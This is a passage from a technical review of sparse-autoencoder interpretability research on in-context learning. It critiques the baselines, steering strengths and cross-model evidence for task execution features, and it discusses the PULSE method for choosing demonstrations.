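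The researchers say their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is a stronger claim than their statistics support. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In the table, only the SAE with partly random directions matches the trained one on editing. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature of the model, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas a fully random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of 0.02. As the required similarity to the starting point rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. Directions drawn in the same way but kept fixed scored 0.562. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for causal tests, though a small amount of learning helps a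 lot.

A separate experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov's group generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The experiment didn't include gated SAEs, which Kharlapenko and colleagues trained, and real features are correlated in ways the artificial ones weren't, so the percentages may not carry over. But the result suggests that an SAE could easily lack a feature for a task that is rare in its training text, or replace it with a mixture of others.

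Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the random baselines on the same data as the SAE under study, then giving them all the test meant to show that the features are meaningful. For execution features, this would mean training baseline SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, cleaning the same task vectors with each SAE, and adding the surviving features one at a time at a strength of 15.

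Single features from a dictionary of fixed random directions should do badly at lowering the loss on one task without affecting the others. In 2,048 dimensions, the best of 32,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to any given direction. Adding it at a strength of 15 would supply about 1.5 units of the antonym direction, for example, and nearly 15 units perpendicular to it. If single random features did pass this test, the results in Gemma 1 2B would be weak evidence about what the SAE had learned. Cleaning is a weaker test, because the optimiser can combine several random directions into a useful vector.

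The removal experiments need the same control, which would mean applying the 90% rule to an SAE with random directions and removing the features the rule selects. The model's internal states on prompts for the same task have a part in common, so removing any set of features that are nearly always active on those prompts might damage that part, even if the directions are meaningless. The matched controls don't rule this out, because they come from the same trained dictionary and are active less consistently than the selected features.

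## How far does the method extend to other models and tasks?

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their full set of experiments only on Gemma 1 2B. They repeated some of them on three other open models, also from 2024:

| Experiment | Gemma 1 2B | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning task vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding single execution features | Yes | A few features | Yes | No |
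| Subtracting single execution features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finding and adding detection features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tracing circuits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Removing detection features and measuring execution features | Yes | No | No | No |

The table covers only this group's experiments, not any later replications in larger or newer models.

Kharlapenko and colleagues report finding execution features across several architectures and scales. The evidence is strongest for Gemma 2 2B, where they added features one at a time and published example texts from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. In Phi-3, they steered with a few task-related features but published no comparison across all the tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, they report only that cleaned vectors kept their effect on the loss with fewer features. An optimiser can achieve that without finding any feature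 that induces a task by itself, so this result is not direct evidence of execution features in the largest of the four models.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* doesn't fill the gaps in the last column. A different group wrote it, and its circuits aren't for in-context tasks. But it mentions that Marks and colleagues had applied their original circuit method to Gemma 2 2B, so searching that model for detection features looks feasible.

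### Settings that changed between models

| Model | Layers | Layer used | Share of depth | Learning rate for cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 18 | 12 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16 | 62% | 0.3 or 0.15 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 32 | 18 | 56% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 20 | 48% | 0.05 |

In each model, the group used the layer where task vectors worked best. That layer comes proportionally earlier in the deeper models, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and they also differ in ways other than depth. For a fifth model, measuring the effect of task vectors at every layer would be safer than guessing from the table. The measurement doesn't require an SAE, so one could find the best layer first and then train a single SAE there.

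The best layer can also depend on the task. In the first Phi-3 experiments, antonym vectors began to work at around layer 13 and English-to-Spanish vectors at around layer 17, so layer 18 is late enough for both.

Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same learning rate for every task with a given model and dictionary, so they didn't have to tune it 23 times. For Gemma 2 9B, they lowered the rate from the usual 0.15 to 0.05 and stopped only after the number of active features had stayed the same for 200 steps, instead of the usual 50. The weights can still move about as far before the search stops. With Adam, a weight that keeps moving in one direction can cover about 10 units in 200 steps at the lower rate, compared with 7.5 units in 50 steps at the usual rate.

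### A separate steering strength for each feature

A common strength of 15 worked well enough for the execution features in Gemma 1 2B, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found no such value for Gemma 2 2B. They tried several strengths from 30 to 300 for each feature and chose the one that gave the largest fall in loss on any task. They then used that strength to measure the feature's effect on all the other tasks. (The higher numbers don't necessarily mean a stronger push, because residual vectors differ in length between models.)

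Adjusting the strength to each feature is reasonable, but choosing the best result from many attempts favours lucky ones. Suppose a useless feature gives loss ratios that vary randomly around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the researchers try five strengths on each of 23 tasks. If the 115 results are independent, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.92. The heatmap would then show a feature that lowers the loss by 8% on one task and has little effect on the others, which is how a weak but specific execution feature would also look.

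A feature that halves the loss is very unlikely to arise by chance in this way, but the procedure can still make it look more specific to one task than it is. If a feature helps most with antonyms at a strength of 60 and with plurals at 200, the heatmap will use whichever strength gives the larger improvement and may show no effect on the other task.

The strength of 15 in Gemma 1 2B also came from preliminary runs, but there the group chose one value for all features rather than one for each. The Gemma 2 heatmaps have a different advantage, because they show the unfiltered changes in loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues judge the features in the two models to be about equally specific. To check this, one could choose each strength on one batch of word pairs and measure the effects on another, or use the feature's average activation on the arrows of real few-shot prompts as the strength. The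 second option doesn't involve the loss, so it couldn't favour lucky results.

### What kind of dictionary works, and what does it cost?

Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned task vectors for both Gemma 2 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and cleaning worked with both sizes. In the 2B model, the larger dictionary seemed to give more strong features per task. Besides the causes discussed earlier, the learning rate could explain this difference, since it was 0.3 for the smaller dictionary and 0.15 for the larger one. A fair comparison would use the same range of learning rates for both.

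The finding that cleaning works better with denser SAEs comes from Gemma 2 2B. Sparsity here is the fraction of originally active features that remain after cleaning, so a denser SAE can score better and still leave more features to interpret. In a hypothetical case, a sparse SAE might start with 20 active features and keep 6 (30%), while a dense one starts with 100 and keeps 15 (15%).

Google DeepMind had already published SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models, but the group had to train its own for Gemma 1 2B and Phi-3. Training one SAE for Gemma 1 2B took about three hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips. Cleaning at one layer requires only one SAE, while the circuit search needs three for each of its eight layers, or 24 in total.

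The full suite of 54 dictionaries is bigger than the model itself. A dictionary with 31,000 features needs an encoder and a decoder of 31,000 × 2,048 weights each, about 127 million in total. If all 54 are this size, they contain nearly 7 billion weights, compared with 2.5 billion in Gemma 1 2B. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* estimates that the same approach would take 240 SAEs for an 80-layer Llama model, and instead places SAEs in the residual stream only about every ten layers. The resulting circuit shows what information the model needs at those points, but not where or how the model computes it. For in-context tasks, it could reveal both detection and execution features but miss the attention step between them.

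The SAEs' training text matters too. For Phi-3, the group replaced web pages with text that the model had generated, which included many maths problems and was formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. An SAE trained on such text might have few features for plurals or capital cities. Differences between the Phi-3 and Gemma results may therefore come from the SAEs as well as the models.

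### Tasks with longer answers

The method depends on the format of the 23 tasks, where an arrow usually links one word or name to another. Steering adds the execution feature only at the arrow, when the model is about to predict the first token of the answer. Later tokens in a longer answer can benefit only if attention heads carry information forward from the arrow, or if the first token is enough for the model to continue correctly. After cleaning, the English-to-Spanish vector lowered the loss on whole sentences, but Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't look for the features responsible at the later tokens.

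Averaging over arrows also assumes that the model performs the same operation after each one. That is reasonable for antonyms but not for a worked solution to a maths problem, where the model may add in one line and divide in the next. The individual steps may have execution features, but a single vector taken just before the solution wouldn't necessarily contain them.

### Recognising a task and learning one

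The antonym feature can only help a model that already knows what antonyms are. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which models use demonstrations. In *task recognition*, the demonstrations indicate which familiar task to perform, and the model relies on what it learned in training. In *task learning*, the model acquires a new mapping from the pairs in the prompt. If a model only recognises tasks, it should give the same answer when it sees the inputs and outputs as two separate lists:

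$$p(y \mid x, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ a possible answer, and $(x_i, y_i)$ the demonstrations.

Pan and colleagues tested the two abilities on 16 text classification datasets by changing the labels in the demonstrations. In one version, every text got a random label from the usual set, so a hostile film review might be labeled "positive". The pairs contained no useful information, so only recognition could help. In the other version, numbers replaced the labels and the prompt didn't describe the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the pairs. The researchers changed which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt, because even "0" turned out to have a negative connotation for the models.

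With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even models with 350 million parameters beat chance after eight demonstrations, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT, two model families from before 2023. With numbers as labels, extra demonstrations helped small models little but large ones a great deal. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels.

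A model's size no longer reliably predicts whether it can learn a new mapping. In 2026, Gao and Gao used models of only three to four billion parameters to study arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Training also affects the balance between task recognition and task learning. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the distinction by examining attention heads.

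The 23 tasks in Gemma 1 2B are familiar, but they don't all count as recognition by the strict definition. Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B usually failed to name capitals when the prompt paired countries with the wrong ones, as in "France → London", even though the inputs were still countries and the outputs still capitals. The model was using the pairs to identify a task it already knew. For execution features, it therefore matters whether the model knew the mapping before it read the prompt, not whether it needs the pairs to identify the task.

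A prompt can define a new mapping, such as "cat → 3, oak → 7, dog → 3, pine →", where animals get 3 and trees get 7. Another prompt could reverse the two numbers. If task vectors work for these mappings, the two prompts must produce different vectors, because the same vector can't make the model answer both 7 and 3 after "pine →" with no examples. An SAE trained on web text probably has no feature for "trees get 7". Adding a feature for trees to a feature for 7 wouldn't be enough, because the sum doesn't specify that 7 goes with trees and 3 with animals.

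The model might never form such a vector. It could search the earlier demonstrations for one that resembles "pine" and copy its label, as Gao and Gao's results suggest for sentence labels. The arrow would then hold the answer for the current query but no general rule, and the model could not apply the rule without the demonstrations. To test this, one could clean task vectors from both versions of the prompt and add them to queries without demonstrations. If neither vector lowered the loss, the mapping would probably depend on information that stays at the demonstrations.

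The boundary between new and familiar mappings may be less sharp than this example suggests. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might learn a "new" mapping by linking it to a concept from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. In that case, existing features could cover many tasks that look new. Kharlapenko and colleagues mention that models might instead reorganise their representations to fit a new context, as other research has found them doing with familiar objects. On tasks where this happens, an execution feature might no longer do what the web texts that activate it suggest.

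### Using SAE features to choose demonstrations

In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply SAE features to a wider range of tasks, though for a different purpose. They look for features that indicate which demonstrations will help a model, then use those features to choose demonstrations for new queries. The tasks include classifying news stories, reviews and emotions, writing sentences, and solving school maths problems. They test the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but use the maths problems only with Llama.

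For the classification tasks, they score the features as follows:

1. For each of 64 training queries, they sample 32 sets of demonstrations and run the model with each set.
2. They measure a set's *utility* by how much it increases the lead of the correct label over the best wrong label, in log-probability, compared with a prompt without demonstrations.
3. They average each feature's activation over all the tokens of the prompt.
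4. They compare every two sets for the same query, and multiply the difference in utility by the difference in the feature's average activation.
5. They average these products and divide by the standard deviation of the activation differences.

If $\Delta U$ is the difference in utility and $\Delta A_j$ the difference in the activation of feature $j$, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta U \, \Delta A_j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta A_j) + \varepsilon}}$$

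where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if one set's utility is higher by 2 and a feature is more active there by 0.3, the pair contributes 0.6. Each query gives 496 pairs, so the average covers 31,744. Comparing sets for the same query prevents easy queries from distorting the scores. For Gemma 2 2B, Hao and colleagues keep the 512 features with the highest scores and the 512 with the lowest.

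They first used these scores to choose among several ready-made sets of demonstrations for each test query. Across four classification datasets, four demonstration counts and both models, this gave the best or joint best accuracy in 30 of 32 comparisons. On average, it beat plain similarity between SAE activations by 3.9 percentage points on Gemma and 3.6 on Llama. So the features carry information about how useful a set will be.

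Scoring every possible set from a large pool would take too long, so the practical version ranks demonstrations one at a time by their similarity to the query. It gives more weight to the selected features, ignores the sign of their scores, and blends the result with plain SAE similarity. This version was best in 25 of 32 comparisons, but its lead over plain similarity fell to 2.9 points on Gemma and 2.0 on Llama.

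Some of the controls raise doubts about how much the choice of features matters in the practical version. These are average accuracies for Gemma 2 2B on the classification datasets with four demonstrations:

| Method of choosing demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blend of selected features and plain SAE similarity | 77.3% |
| Separately trained retriever | 77.3% |
| Plain SAE similarity | 74.7% |
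| Selected features alone | 73.5% |
| Same method on the raw residual stream | 73.4% |
| Random SAE features alone | 72.1% |

The selected features alone are only 1.3 points ahead of random ones, and they do worse than plain similarity. The blend is clearly better than either alone, but Hao and colleagues don't report a blend with random features, so some of the gain could come from blending itself. The separately trained retriever does equally well with feedback from the same number of model runs (2,048). But on the maths problems, the SAE method solved 54.7% and that retriever 44.5%.

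The features also vary a lot between tasks. Any two datasets share between 87 and 207 of their 1,024 selected features, while two random selections from the dictionary would share about 64. Of the features that exactly two datasets share, 44% are associated with higher utility in one and lower utility in the other, close to the 50% expected if the signs were random. But features selected on one dataset worked almost as well on another, averaging 76.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a dataset's own features. Hao and colleagues interpret this as partial transfer. Given how well random features did, it may also mean that the practical version doesn't depend much on which features it uses.

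None of this tests the division into detection and execution features, because averaging over the whole prompt hides where a feature was active. In a 100-token prompt, a detection feature that activates at 6 on four answer tokens and an execution feature that activates at 6 on the token before each would both average 0.24.

Two other results suggest that the selected features are mostly neither detection nor execution features. The highest-scoring ones tend to reflect the content of the demonstrations, such as technology news or praise for a restaurant's desserts. The choice of layer also makes little difference, whereas task vectors have their effect mainly in the middle layers. With four demonstrations, layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B gave the best accuracy, and the best and worst of the 26 layers differed by only 3.2 points. Hao and colleagues don't claim that any single feature causes the model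 to do better. To look for detection and execution features with their method, one could calculate separate scores for the labels and for the tokens just before them, then add the highest-scoring features to prompts without demonstrations.
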